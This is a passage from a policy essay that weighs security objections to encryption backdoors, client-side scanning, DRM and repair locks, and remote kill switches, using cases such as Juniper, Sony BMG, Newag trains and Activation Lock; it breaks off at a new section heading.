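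Better evidence comes from cases where somebody weakened the encryption itself. In the 1990s US export rules led companies to include deliberately weak ciphers in web software. Abelson and colleagues note that these were still causing vulnerabilities in 2015, because website operators were reluctant to drop old software that some customers used. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that somebody had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that the intruder had changed one constant in a random-number generator that experts already suspected of containing an NSA backdoor. Whoever chose the new constant could read customers' private traffic. No law required Juniper to use that generator, but the attack closely matches the engineers' warning, since an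 outsider took over a hidden way into encrypted data.

### What investigators lose

Police usually start by comparing access to encrypted data with a physical search. A warrant lets officers enter a house, by force if they must, but does not help them read a well-encrypted phone. Comey added that criminals will exploit any weakness they find in a product anyway, and that a planned access system is therefore better than one rushed out after a crime.

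Evidence that encryption harms investigations has been uneven. The FBI said it could not open 7,775 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, then admitted in 2018 that counting errors had inflated the figure. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still many devices, but the error damaged officials' credibility, and the FBI never established how many cases it could have solved with the devices' contents.

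Blaze pointed out that in 2010 investigators met encryption in only six of 3,194 authorised wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The federal wiretap report for 2018, however, listed about 190 cases out of roughly 2,900, or about one in 15, in which officials could not decipher the messages. That figure probably understates the problem, because investigators are unlikely to seek an order for a service they know they cannot read.

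Encryption can also delay an investigation without ending it. After a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a US naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI needed more than four months to get into his iPhones, where it found that he had been in touch with al-Qaeda. If there had been a second attacker, the FBI might not have identified them in time.

The strongest claims for lawful access concern child abuse. Companies that can read their users' messages scan them for known abuse images and report matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house. In December 2023 Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger, one of the largest sources of reports. The centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new way of bundling related reports, but after adjusting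 for that, the centre still counted about 7 million fewer incidents. Many reports concern the same images or lead nowhere, so the drop doesn't measure how many children police failed to find. But it suggests that encryption hid a good deal of crime that companies used to see.

Police can also sometimes get messages from the sender's or recipient's device, where most exist in readable form. In 2020, French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and the messages led to thousands of arrests across Europe. But to hack devices, agencies have to keep software flaws secret from the people who could repair them, and the CIA and NSA have reportedly lost control of collections of such flaws.

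### The ghost user

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, tried to answer the technical objections. They accepted that police should not expect access every time, and that a system should not give governments unlimited access to user data or fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. They also wanted governments to be open about what they were asking for.

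Levy and Robinson suggested that, with legal authorisation, a company could silently add the police to an end-to-end encrypted group chat as an extra member. This idea became known as the *ghost user*. In such a chat, the sender's app encrypts each message so that every member's device can open it, and the app relies on the company for the list of devices in the group. Messages would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the police could open them too.

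This proposal avoids much of the 2015 argument because it involves no master key, past messages stay protected, and each use affects a particular conversation. But the company has to give users false information about who can read their messages, and the app has to hide the notice that somebody has joined. In an open letter in May 2019, 47 organisations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, argued that this would undermine authentication, which is how users confirm whom they are talking to. They also warned that the necessary software changes could introduce vulnerabilities for everyone. Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion.

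The objectors had the stronger argument by Levy and Robinson's own standard, since secretly misreporting who is in a chat fundamentally changes the trust between a company and its users. The danger is harder to judge. Companies already control the lists of users' devices, so a hacker or a dishonest employee might add a ghost without any mandate. But a mandate would make the hiding function a permanent part of the app and give officials a reason to oppose improvements that expose ghosts. That conflict has sharpened since 2023, when WhatsApp and Apple introduced ways for a user's device to detect unexpected changes to a contact's keys. A company could not deploy a ghost reliably without weakening those checks.

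### Scanning on the device

*Client-side scanning* checks content on the user's own device before it is encrypted. The software can compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, or use a trained classifier to look for new abuse images or for text that resembles grooming. If it finds something, it can alert the company or the authorities, or only warn the user. Matching known images is much easier than judging whether a conversation is grooming.

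In August 2021, Apple announced a system to scan photos being uploaded to iCloud. It would have alerted Apple only after about 30 matches with known abuse images. Within two weeks, outside researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from existing iPhones and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said further checks would catch such false matches. It postponed the plan in September and dropped it in December 2022.

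*Bugs in Our Pockets*, published by Abelson, Anderson and twelve colleagues in October 2021, argued that scanning messages on the phone before they are encrypted leaves encryption technically intact but removes much of its purpose. An ordinary wiretap affects one suspect, whereas a scanner is on everyone's phone. Users cannot check what the list of forbidden images contains, and a government could order a company to add political material to it. Criminals can study the scanner and alter their images to avoid a match. A user's enemy could send them an innocent-looking picture that sets off a false alarm.

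The Apple episode confirmed that outsiders could quickly extract and trick the matching software. Apple never switched the system on, so the episode did not test the prediction that governments would widen the search. Computer scientists have no special authority on that question, which is about political behavior. But legislators could reduce the risk by limiting the system's purpose in law and letting outsiders audit the list of material it searches for.

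In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson separated different kinds of abuse, such as adults sharing known images with each other and adults grooming children, because each might need a different safeguard. To keep a government from adding its own targets, they proposed that a scanner search only for images that child-protection groups in several countries had all listed. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations.

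Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist and co-author of the 2015 and 2021 reports, replied in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He welcomed their attention to the details but doubted that the technology could do what the authorities wanted, especially with text. He also objected to seeing the problem from the position of intelligence agencies and companies that sell surveillance software, and argued that children at risk need local police, teachers and social workers more than they need an algorithm.

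False alarms are already a problem for drunk-driving detectors and are likely to be worse for text scanning, because grooming is probably far rarer among messages than drunk driving is among car trips. Suppose people send a billion messages a day, one in a million involves a grooming attempt, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one innocent message in a thousand. It would find 900 real cases and raise about a million false alarms, roughly 1,100 for each real case. These numbers are invented, and real ones have to come from independent evaluations of each tool. Matching known images has a much lower error rate, so evidence against text scanning should not be used to reject image matching.

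### The proposals in December 2026

The British government has gone furthest in seeking access to encrypted data. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps encryption keys for iCloud data on users' own devices, so Apple cannot hand the data over even in response to a lawful request. In January 2025 the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, secretly ordered Apple to maintain a means of accessing users' data. Computer Weekly found from a court document that the order covered all iCloud data, not only data protected by the optional feature. It applied to Apple's users worldwide, according to an *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) by FIPR, a British information policy think tank.

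The public learned of the order only from a leak in February 2025, because the law bars companies from disclosing such notices. Apple then withdrew the feature for new users in the UK and gave existing users time to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused, according to *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025), a notice from 11KBW, the barristers' chambers that acted for Apple.

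American officials objected to a British order to Apple that could reach American citizens' data. In August 2025 they said that Britain had agreed to drop it, but the Home Office soon issued another, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. CyberInsider, citing the Financial Times, reports that the new order covers only UK customers and that Apple challenged it in July 2026. On 4 August, Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group contesting the same powers, announced that the tribunal had notified it of Apple's complaint.

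Abelson and colleagues wrote that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access, and this dispute supports their view. The order's only publicly visible effect so far is that British customers have lost a protection available elsewhere. It is unknown whether the police have gained any evidence in return, and because the orders are secret, outsiders cannot easily find out.

The European Commission proposed a regulation in May 2022 that would have let authorities order services, including encrypted platforms, to detect child-abuse material. Hundreds of scientists signed open letters against it. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted services. In November 2025 the member states' governments also dropped compulsory scanning from their position and favored letting companies scan voluntarily. The Commission had published a plan for lawful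 access to data in June 2025, which promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption. Because the EU is pursuing access to encrypted evidence separately from scanning, a vote against scanning does not settle the dispute over access.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-2 in June 2025. It would have let ministers order communications companies to build and maintain access capabilities, but companies would not have had to introduce a "systemic vulnerability". In October the government moved many of the bill's border measures into another bill that left out the lawful-access powers. An exception like this addresses the engineers' concerns only if the law defines "systemic vulnerability" well. A ghost function that officials can aim at one person might count as targeted under one definition, and as systemic under another because its code is on every phone.

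*Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) reported that the U.S. Congress was due to vote in the second week of December 2026 on an annual defense bill that might include the STOP CSAM Act. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the act. Senator Josh Hawley had announced in July that the Senate's version of the bill included it. As introduced in 2025, the act would let victims sue services that recklessly host or promote child-abuse material. It does not order companies to build a backdoor, and it provides a defense for a service that could not remove the material without compromising its encryption. But the company would have to prove that defense in court, so it might weaken its encryption to avoid the lawsuit. An adviser assessing the bill has to judge how companies would react to liability,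 and tests of a particular access system would not help much.

### Which predictions came true

Engineers were right that intruders would go after interception systems, both in phone companies and in the FBI itself. The Juniper case also confirms that an outsider can take over a hidden weakness in encryption. Nobody has observed the theft of a national store of escrowed keys, since governments have not put one into wide use. The record also doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the yearly chance that a system will be captured. It leaves out undetected break-ins, and a handful of known ones in thirty years would be alarming for a single key-holding office but much less so for hundreds of phone companies.

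Officials have made poor predictions too. Abelson and colleagues cite an FBI unit's 1992 warning, which proved wrong, that within three years investigators would understand no more than 40% of wiretapped communications, and perhaps none. But later figures show that people who were reassured by the handful of encrypted wiretaps in 2010 were also premature.

Several objectors had commercial interests at stake. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp all signed the letter against the ghost user, and Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones. Most contributors to the 2015 report worked at universities, but Josh Benaloh was a cryptographer at Microsoft and Bruce Schneier was chief technology officer of a security company. A company with this interest does not always oppose access to users' content, as Apple's 2021 scanning plan shows. On the government's side, the police and intelligence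 agencies wanted the powers for themselves, and companies that sell scanning tools would gain customers.

Publishing the result in 1994 went against Blaze's interests, because Blaze worked for AT&T, which was selling the Clipper phone. A company spokesman told a reporter that the result did not apply to the phone, according to an article archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Blaze recalls that executives elsewhere in AT&T could not understand why a researcher would publish such a thing, while the managers of Bell Laboratories defended publication regardless of its effect on sales.

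## Copy protection and repair locks

Companies want copy protection, whereas they mostly opposed the control that governments wanted in the encryption disputes. Engineers object to what copy protection does to customers' machines. Manufacturers also use digital locks to decide who can repair a product, and some have told regulators that opening those locks would be dangerous.

### How the locks work

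*Digital rights management* (DRM) means technical locks that limit what buyers can do with a work or device. A streaming service, for example, encrypts a film so that only an approved player can show it. Two people who encrypt their messages both want to keep the key secret, but DRM is meant to stop the customer, whose player must contain the key to show the film. Designers therefore have to hide the key from the player's owner, who can take the player apart at leisure. If owners can't see what a program is doing, they also can't tell whether it is doing harm.

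Skilled owners often get past such locks, so copyright companies wanted the law to protect the locks too. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Section 1201 of the act, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* reproduces in full, forbids bypassing, without the copyright owner's authority, a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. Software is copyrighted, so the ban can cover a lock on a car or a hospital scanner as well as one on a film.

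Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing locks, but not from the ban on tools for bypassing them. Someone with permission to open a lock may therefore find that nobody can legally sell them the tools to do it.

### Locks that the law protects and locks that it requires

Section 1201 protects locks but generally doesn't require them, so most DRM is not mandated. It also expressly lets manufacturers design products that ignore any particular lock. A record company that finds its lock is harming customers can stop using it, whereas a company legally required to use one would need the law to change. But a customer who removes a harmful lock, or a researcher who examines it, may be breaking the law.

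The same section does contain one mandate, which required makers of analog video recorders to build them so that a signal on commercial tapes would spoil any copy. The mandate gave attackers almost nothing to exploit, because a home video recorder was not connected to a network and did nothing vital.

In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted a broader mandate that never took effect. It required support for the *broadcast flag*, a code in a digital television signal that marked a program as not for redistribution. Televisions, computers and other receivers made from July 2005 on would have had to recognize and obey the flag. Film studios and broadcasters argued that without it, valuable programs would move to pay television. Opponents answered that the threat was overstated, that the flag was inadequate, and that the rules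 would be costly and stifle innovation.

Nine organizations representing libraries and consumers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rules in May 2005. The opinion in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw) held that Congress had never given the FCC power over what a television does after receiving a broadcast. The judges did not rule on the other objections, so their decision is not evidence of whether the flag was a good or safe idea. Later events are better evidence about the studios' prediction, since broadcasters went on showing major sports and drama in high definition without the flag.

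### The Sony BMG discs

The best-documented case of copy protection harming its users involved no mandate. On 31 October 2005 the software engineer Mark Russinovich reported finding a *rootkit*, software designed to hide an intruder's presence, on one of his computers. It had come from a music CD sold by Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, the Princeton University computer scientists Halderman and Felten analyzed XCP and MediaMax, the two copy-protection systems that Sony BMG had bought from outside suppliers.

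A CD has to work in ordinary players, so Sony BMG could not encrypt the music. Its discs relied on a Windows feature called autorun, which started a program as soon as someone inserted a disc. The program installed a driver that checked every CD inserted afterward. If the driver recognized a protected disc, it let Sony BMG's player read the music but corrupted the sound for any other program. XCP, one of the programs Sony BMG used, did this by replacing the music with random noise.

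Owners could stop this by deleting the driver, so XCP's makers hid it. The rootkit altered four of the basic Windows functions that programs use to list files and running processes. Windows then left out anything whose name began with a certain five-character prefix. The rootkit did not check whether the hidden item belonged to XCP, so any malicious program with the same prefix in its name would be hidden too, even from an administrator's tools. Halderman and Felten cite two Trojan horses, malicious programs disguised as something harmless, that exploited this.

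The MediaMax installer copied almost 12 megabytes of files to the computer before showing the licence agreement, and left them there if the user refused it. Other researchers found that version 5 let any user of the computer replace those files with hostile code, which would run the next time somebody played a protected disc. Sony BMG issued a patch, but it opened one of the vulnerable files to check its version, which could also run the hostile code.

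The uninstallers created a worse risk than the hidden files, which helped only malware that had already reached a computer. To remove XCP, a customer at first had to fill in two online forms and wait days for two emails. After complaints, the suppliers let people uninstall from a web page, using a small program that the page could control through the browser. This program downloaded code from whatever address the page gave it and ran the code without checking its source. It also stayed on the computer afterwards, so any malicious website the customer visited later could use it to install anything, including malware. Both suppliers made the same mistake, and Halderman and Felten point out that checking a digital signature on the code could have prevented it.

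The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put sales at about 3 million discs with XCP, 5.7 million with MediaMax 5 and 8.4 million with MediaMax 3. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007), the FTC described security holes in XCP and MediaMax 5, which were on about 8.7 million of the discs sold. Halderman and Felten took higher figures from a class-action lawsuit, more than 4.7 million discs with XCP and over 20 million with MediaMax, but these may include unsold discs.

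Nobody outside the companies knew how many computers had the software. Kaminsky (2005), in *Welcome To Planet Sony*, estimated its spread by looking for traces of its connections to Sony's servers. Before connecting, a computer gets the server's address from a name server, a kind of internet directory, which stores the answer for a while. Kaminsky found traces of such requests on at least 568,200 name servers, after excluding 353,200 that would have given unreliable results. This is not a count of computers, because one name server can handle requests from a single household or from thousands of people. Schneier, in *Still More on Sony's DRM Rootkit*, suspected that the figure was too high for the likely sales of the discs, but thought the method was sound.

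This evidence shows that there was a danger, but nobody reported how many people the two Trojans harmed. Even so, the case for the locks was weak. Customers could keep the software from starting by holding down the Shift key while inserting a disc, or by covering the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Once one person put an unprotected copy on a file-sharing network, everyone else could get it there. The locks may have deterred some casual copying, but that benefited the record company while customers bore the risk. Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs, and its settlement with the FTC required it to pay customers up to $150 each for damage caused by trying to remove the software.

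Halderman and Felten attribute the design partly to the suppliers' financial incentives. The suppliers were small start-ups with little reputation to lose, so they could accept risks that a large record company would not. They also gained from having their software on as many computers as possible, because it could then control other labels' discs. Sony BMG probably did not know enough about the software to restrain the suppliers. A legislator who relies on a supplier's word about a mandated control could be in the same position.

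Film and music services have since used DRM for years without a similar scandal, so Sony BMG's mistakes do not show that every copy lock is unsafe. Some of the faults were careless programming that another company might have avoided. But the rootkit was deliberate, and it followed from the aim of keeping owners from removing the lock. Engineers reviewing a new lock can ask whether it has to be hidden from the owner, and what else could be hidden the same way.

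### Researchers and the threat of lawsuits

Felten had already faced a legal threat under section 1201. In September 2000 a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to try to remove its *watermarks*, faint signals in a recording that compliant players would detect. Felten's team defeated them and gave up a chance at the prize money, which would have required confidentiality. In April 2001, shortly before the team was to present its results, the Initiative sent a letter warning that publication could expose the team to legal action under the 1998 act. The team withdrew the paper. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose lawyer had signed the letter, later said that it had never meant to sue. The team presented the paper that August, and a judge dismissed the team's lawsuit seeking a ruling that publication was legal.

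Two years later, Halderman published the Shift-key trick for bypassing an early version of MediaMax. The supplier, SunnComm, announced it would sue but dropped the plan within days. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Halderman knew of flaws in Sony BMG's discs in 2005, before Russinovich's report, but delayed disclosing them for several weeks to consult lawyers. Several of those lawyers appear in the acknowledgments of the 2006 paper.

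None of these threats led to a judgment against a researcher, but a threat can delay a warning even if no court would have upheld it. If outsiders risk a lawsuit by examining a product, the absence of published flaws is poor evidence for regulators that the product is safe.

Congress included only narrow exceptions for research in the original act. The security testing exception requires authorization from the owner or operator of the computer, and the encryption research exception requires a good-faith attempt to get permission first. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress exempted people who investigated or corrected security flaws caused by copy protection on CDs. In 2015 the Librarian added a broader exemption for good-faith research on certain kinds of device, then expanded it in 2018, according to *Expanded Protections for Security Researchers Under DMCA Sec. 1201* (2018) by Rapid7, a security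 company whose staff do such research.

The exemptions last only three years, and their supporters have to make the case for them. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in its rule that it recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence favors one. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the office refused an exemption that year for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. The office reasoned that an exemption would not help researchers because their difficulties came from the companies that control the online platforms, not from section 1201.

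On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption until 2030 except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Security researchers can therefore expect to keep theirs.

### Copy protection in web browsers

In the 2010s, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, had a similar argument over research. Film companies and streaming services wanted browsers to play protected video without separate plug-ins such as Flash. The proposed standard, Encrypted Media Extensions, let a web page pass encrypted video to a closed DRM module in or alongside the browser. The standard was public, but section 1201 could deter people from examining the modules.

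The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a W3C member, proposed a compromise in which participating companies would promise not to use laws like section 1201 against people who bypassed the locks for lawful purposes, such as finding security flaws. The members could not agree on this, and W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard without it in July 2017. After an appeal, 58% of the members who voted supported the decision, 31% opposed it and the rest abstained. The standard became official that September, and the foundation resigned from W3C.

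Supporters reasonably argued that streaming services would use DRM anyway, and that a browser can confine a small module more tightly than the old plug-ins, which had poor security records. This answered much of the worry about users' computers, but it was no reason to refuse researchers protection from lawsuits.

There is some evidence that DRM code can weaken other defenses. In 2016 the researcher Gal Beniamini extracted the keys that protect stored data on Android phones with certain Qualcomm chips. One step exploited a flaw in Widevine, Google's DRM system, which ran in a specially protected part of the chip. The flaw was in the phone version, not a browser module, and the manufacturers had issued patches. Beniamini found it by examining the kind of code that section 1201 can discourage people from studying.

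### When a manufacturer says that opening a lock is unsafe

The company that owns the lock can also make the security claim. Apple has used it against rival app stores, and many manufacturers use it against independent repair. Owners who want to choose their repair shop may need diagnostic software, spare parts that the device will accept, or a way past a password. Manufacturers have answered that giving outsiders this access could make a device unsafe or expose customers' data.

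In 2021 the FTC reported to Congress that there was "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions". It based its findings mainly on public comments and research it had requested for a 2019 workshop. iFixit, which sells parts and repair tools and so has a stake in the issue, highlighted the report's finding that manufacturers had offered no empirical evidence for their fears about liability and damage to their reputations. Manufacturers had good reason to submit any strong evidence they had, so its absence counts against them. But that absence doesn't prove that every repair is safe, because the FTC reviewed submissions and did not test repaired devices.

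Medical devices are a harder case, since a bad repair can injure a patient. Since 2021 an exemption from section 1201 has let independent companies bypass software locks to diagnose and repair them. Some opponents of renewing it cited cybersecurity. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, wrote that it did not share the view that an exemption would "necessarily and materially jeopardize" their safety, according to the trade publication DOTmed. The FDA (2024) repeated this position to the Copyright Office. The FDA's view carries more weight than either industry's because the agency sells neither scanners nor repairs, but its wording does not rule out some bad repairs.

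The manufacturers' trade associations also challenged the exemption in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it on 1 September 2026 (LAW.co, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). The judges ruled on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, so the decision offers little evidence about patient safety. Because opponents raised meaningful objections to renewal, the Copyright Office will consider the exemption as if it were new, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026.

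### The Massachusetts vehicle-data law

In November 2020, about three-quarters of Massachusetts voters approved a law on access to car data. Many new cars send information about their condition to the manufacturer wirelessly, and independent mechanics feared that only dealers would be able to use it. The law required manufacturers of these cars, starting with 2022 models, to provide an open platform that let owners and the repair shops they authorized read mechanical data and send commands to the car for maintenance, diagnosis and repair.

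Both sides had money at stake. Carmakers funded the campaign against the measure, parts retailers and the repair industry funded the campaign for it, and each campaign raised more than $20 million. One carmaker advertisement suggested that a sexual predator could use the data to stalk a victim. But the measure covered data related to repair and gave access to the owner and people the owner chose, so it gave strangers no right to track anyone. The claim about commands was more serious, because if many cars accept instructions over the internet through a common platform, somebody who breaks into it might be able to interfere with all of them.

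The carmakers' association sued to block the law. In June 2023 NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, which has no repair business, sided with the carmakers and told them not to comply. It warned that open remote access could let a distant attacker send commands to a car's steering, brakes or accelerator, and said that federal safety law overrode the state's requirement.

In August 2023, after talks with the state's lawyers, NHTSA accepted a narrower design. Manufacturers could comply by giving repair shops access through a short-range wireless connection such as Bluetooth, which would require a mechanic or an attacker to be near the car. This greatly reduced *D*, the damage from a successful attack in the net-risk formula, because one break-in would no longer reach a whole fleet. NHTSA still held its original concern, but the new design met the mechanics' needs without the dangerous feature.

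The case partly supports each side. The original text raised a real danger, but it came from remote commands, which repair shops do not need to fix a car. The carmakers could have proposed the short-range version. Instead, Subaru and Kia switched off their wireless services in new cars sold in Massachusetts, so customers lost features such as remote starting. A federal judge ruled against the carmakers' association in February 2025, and it appealed.

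### The locked trains in Poland

In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after maintenance at SPS, an independent workshop that had won the maintenance contract over Newag. The trains belonged to a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS could not find a mechanical fault, so it hired three security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector. The researchers extracted the software from the trains' control computers and compared the versions.

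Researchers reported in December 2023 that the software in Newag trains contained hidden code that could disable them. Some versions locked a train that stayed for several days at certain coordinates, which matched the locations of competitors' workshops. Others locked a train after a component was replaced or reported a false fault on a set date. The researchers also found an undocumented button sequence in the driver's cab that unlocked some of the trains. Journalists published the findings, and the researchers presented them at a computer-security conference in Germany.

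Newag denied putting any such locks in its software, suggested that hackers might have tampered with the trains, and called the allegations slander by a competitor. It also asked the railway regulator to withdraw the affected trains, saying that interference with their software threatened passengers. The researchers said they had not altered the software. Newag sued both them and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the first hearing took place in Warsaw in August 2024. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. When the researchers described the lawsuits at another conference that December, no court had decided who wrote the hidden code.

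SPS also had an interest in the outcome, since it was losing work and had paid for the analysis. But the researchers published technical details that other experts could check against the trains. Newag suggested tampering, but it would then have to explain how similar code got into trains at several railways.

Unauthorized changes to a train's software could well be dangerous, as Newag warned, and a lock that reacts to a replaced component might have a safety purpose. A list of competitors' workshops is much harder to explain as a safety measure. A lock meant to protect passengers should respond to something that endangers them, such as a brake fault, wherever the train is parked.

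## Remote disabling of phones, vehicles and industrial plant

The hidden code in the Polish trains could stop them without the railway's consent. Other products openly include a *remote disable*, a function that lets someone at a distance stop a device from working. Politicians and journalists often call it a kill switch. Security objections to such functions have had mixed success, and those about mobile phones have been the least successful.

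### Phone kill switches

In 2013 almost one in three robberies in the United States involved a phone, according to ABA Journal's *Carriers nix proposed 'kill switch' solution to problem of rampant smartphone thefts*. That June the New York attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and the San Francisco district attorney, George Gascón, began campaigning for manufacturers to install technology that would make a stolen phone useless. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, opposed the idea in an FCC filing the same month.

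CTIA assumed that operators would disable a stolen phone by sending it a "kill message", perhaps a special text message, as Computerworld reported. Every operator would have to know the message's format, so nobody could keep it secret. A hacker who learned it could send it to one phone number after another and permanently disable whole groups of phones, including those of soldiers and police officers. People whose phones were disabled could not call the emergency services, and a stolen phone would stay useless after its owner got it back. CTIA preferred a shared database that would let operators block stolen phones from their networks.

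Gascón said that emails about Samsung's proposal to install anti-theft software suggested the carriers were also protecting their income from theft insurance. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, estimated in 2014 that kill switches could save American consumers about $2.6 billion a year, mostly through cheaper insurance. According to RCR Wireless, the carriers denied that insurance income was their motive and repeated their warning about hackers, and their motive did not affect whether a hacker could forge a kill message.

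Manufacturers adopted a design that had no kill message. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When an owner turns on the phone's location feature, Apple links the phone to that owner's account. A thief can erase the phone, but setting it up again requires a connection to Apple's server and the owner's password.

In April 2014 CTIA announced that the main manufacturers and carriers would offer a free anti-theft tool on new phones from July 2015. Minnesota passed a law requiring one in May, and California followed in August. According to eWeek's *FCC Asks Wireless Carriers to Help Cut Smartphone Thefts by Q1 2015*, California's law gave the phone's user control of the disabling mechanism. The law also required that owners be able to reverse the lock and opt out of it.

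These choices answered most of CTIA's objections. Hackers had no universal message to copy, a locked phone could still call the emergency services, and owners who recovered their phones could unlock them. CTIA had good reason to call the design it imagined dangerous, but not to reject kill switches altogether. One remaining danger is that an intruder who took over Apple's or Google's servers might be able to lock many phones at once.

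iPhone thefts fell soon after Apple introduced the lock. Engadget's *Police say Apple's anti-theft switches have dramatically reduced iPhone thefts* (2014) compared thefts in the six months before and after. In February 2015 Schneiderman, Gascón and the mayor of London, Boris Johnson, released figures for a longer period, which SC Magazine reported.

| City | iPhone robberies, first six months | iPhone robberies, longer period | All phones, longer period |
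|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −38% | −40% | −27% |
| New York | −19% | −25% | −16% |
| London | −24% | not given | about −50% |

Sources give different dates for the later American figures. SC Magazine gives January 2013 to December 2014, while Reuters' *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) describes the iPhone figures as covering the 12 months after the lock appeared. Surveys by the magazine Consumer Reports also found that the number of phones stolen nationwide fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, but its *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) cautions that the two surveys differed slightly.

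The lock probably caused some of the decline, but it is hard to know how much. According to PYMNTS, owners had to turn it on themselves until Apple made it the default in September 2014, which left many iPhones unprotected for most of the period. Johnson also credited police enforcement in London, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. Some thieves changed targets. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products rose while robberies of Apple products fell, which Schneiderman took as a sign that criminals were choosing phones without a lock.

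In New York, the 25% fall in iPhone robberies could by itself account for the 16% fall in all phone robberies only if iPhones made up at least 64% of the phones taken. If their share was smaller, robberies of other phones must have fallen too, perhaps because of better policing or because Samsung began adding its own lock in 2014.

All of these declines came before the Minnesota and California laws began to apply in July 2015, so they are evidence that the lock works, not that the mandate was necessary. The prospect of a mandate probably hurried the industry, though. Unlike voluntary adoption, a mandate also requires every brand to have the lock, which would keep thieves from switching to unprotected brands. Even so, London's phone thefts rose again in the 2020s, when gangs shipped many stolen phones abroad to sell whole or for parts.

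Criminals have also abused these functions. In 2012 intruders persuaded Apple's telephone support to give them access to journalist Mat Honan's account, then remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In May 2014 attackers used stolen passwords and Apple's lost-phone feature to lock the phones of iPhone owners, many of them in Australia, and display a message demanding money. Apple said that nobody had broken into its own service. Owners who had already set a passcode could use it to unlock their phones.

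More recently, thieves have watched people type their passcodes, stolen the phones and changed the account passwords, locking the owners out. In 2024 Apple added a delay before anyone can make such changes when the phone is away from a familiar place. These attacks harmed people one account at a time, unlike the mass disabling that CTIA predicted.

In the United States, the FCC considered requiring carriers to disable phones smuggled into prisons completely at officials' request, not merely cut off their service. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected in a filing that this would create a vulnerability (CDT and EFF, 2018). They distinguished a "hard" kill switch, which disables a phone permanently, from a "soft" one, which the owner can usually reverse. In 2021 the FCC decided to have carriers block the phones from their networks instead, much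 as CTIA had wanted for stolen phones.

### The Texas immobilisers

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold on credit with a device that could sound the horn or stop the car from starting. If a buyer fell behind on payments, staff could send the device a command through a website called Webtech Plus, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*.

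In early 2010, a car dealership's customers began calling to say that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The dealership first suspected mechanical faults. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that some customers had to pay for tow trucks and missed work. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee, who they said had used a colleague's password to disable cars and set off horns, affecting more than 100 vehicles.

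The dealership had closed the former employee's own account when it laid him off. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010), the intruder first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers with the device and began working through it in alphabetical order. The dealership stopped the attack only by resetting its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

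No law required these immobilisers, but the case supports the usual objection to mandated ones. One employee's password gave the intruder control over every car, without any need to break encryption or forge a radio signal. The website could have limited the damage by requiring a second employee to approve each command, or by capping the number of cars one account could disable in a day. The device could only keep a parked car from starting, so the attack left people stranded but did not stop any moving cars.

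### Emergency shutdown in industry

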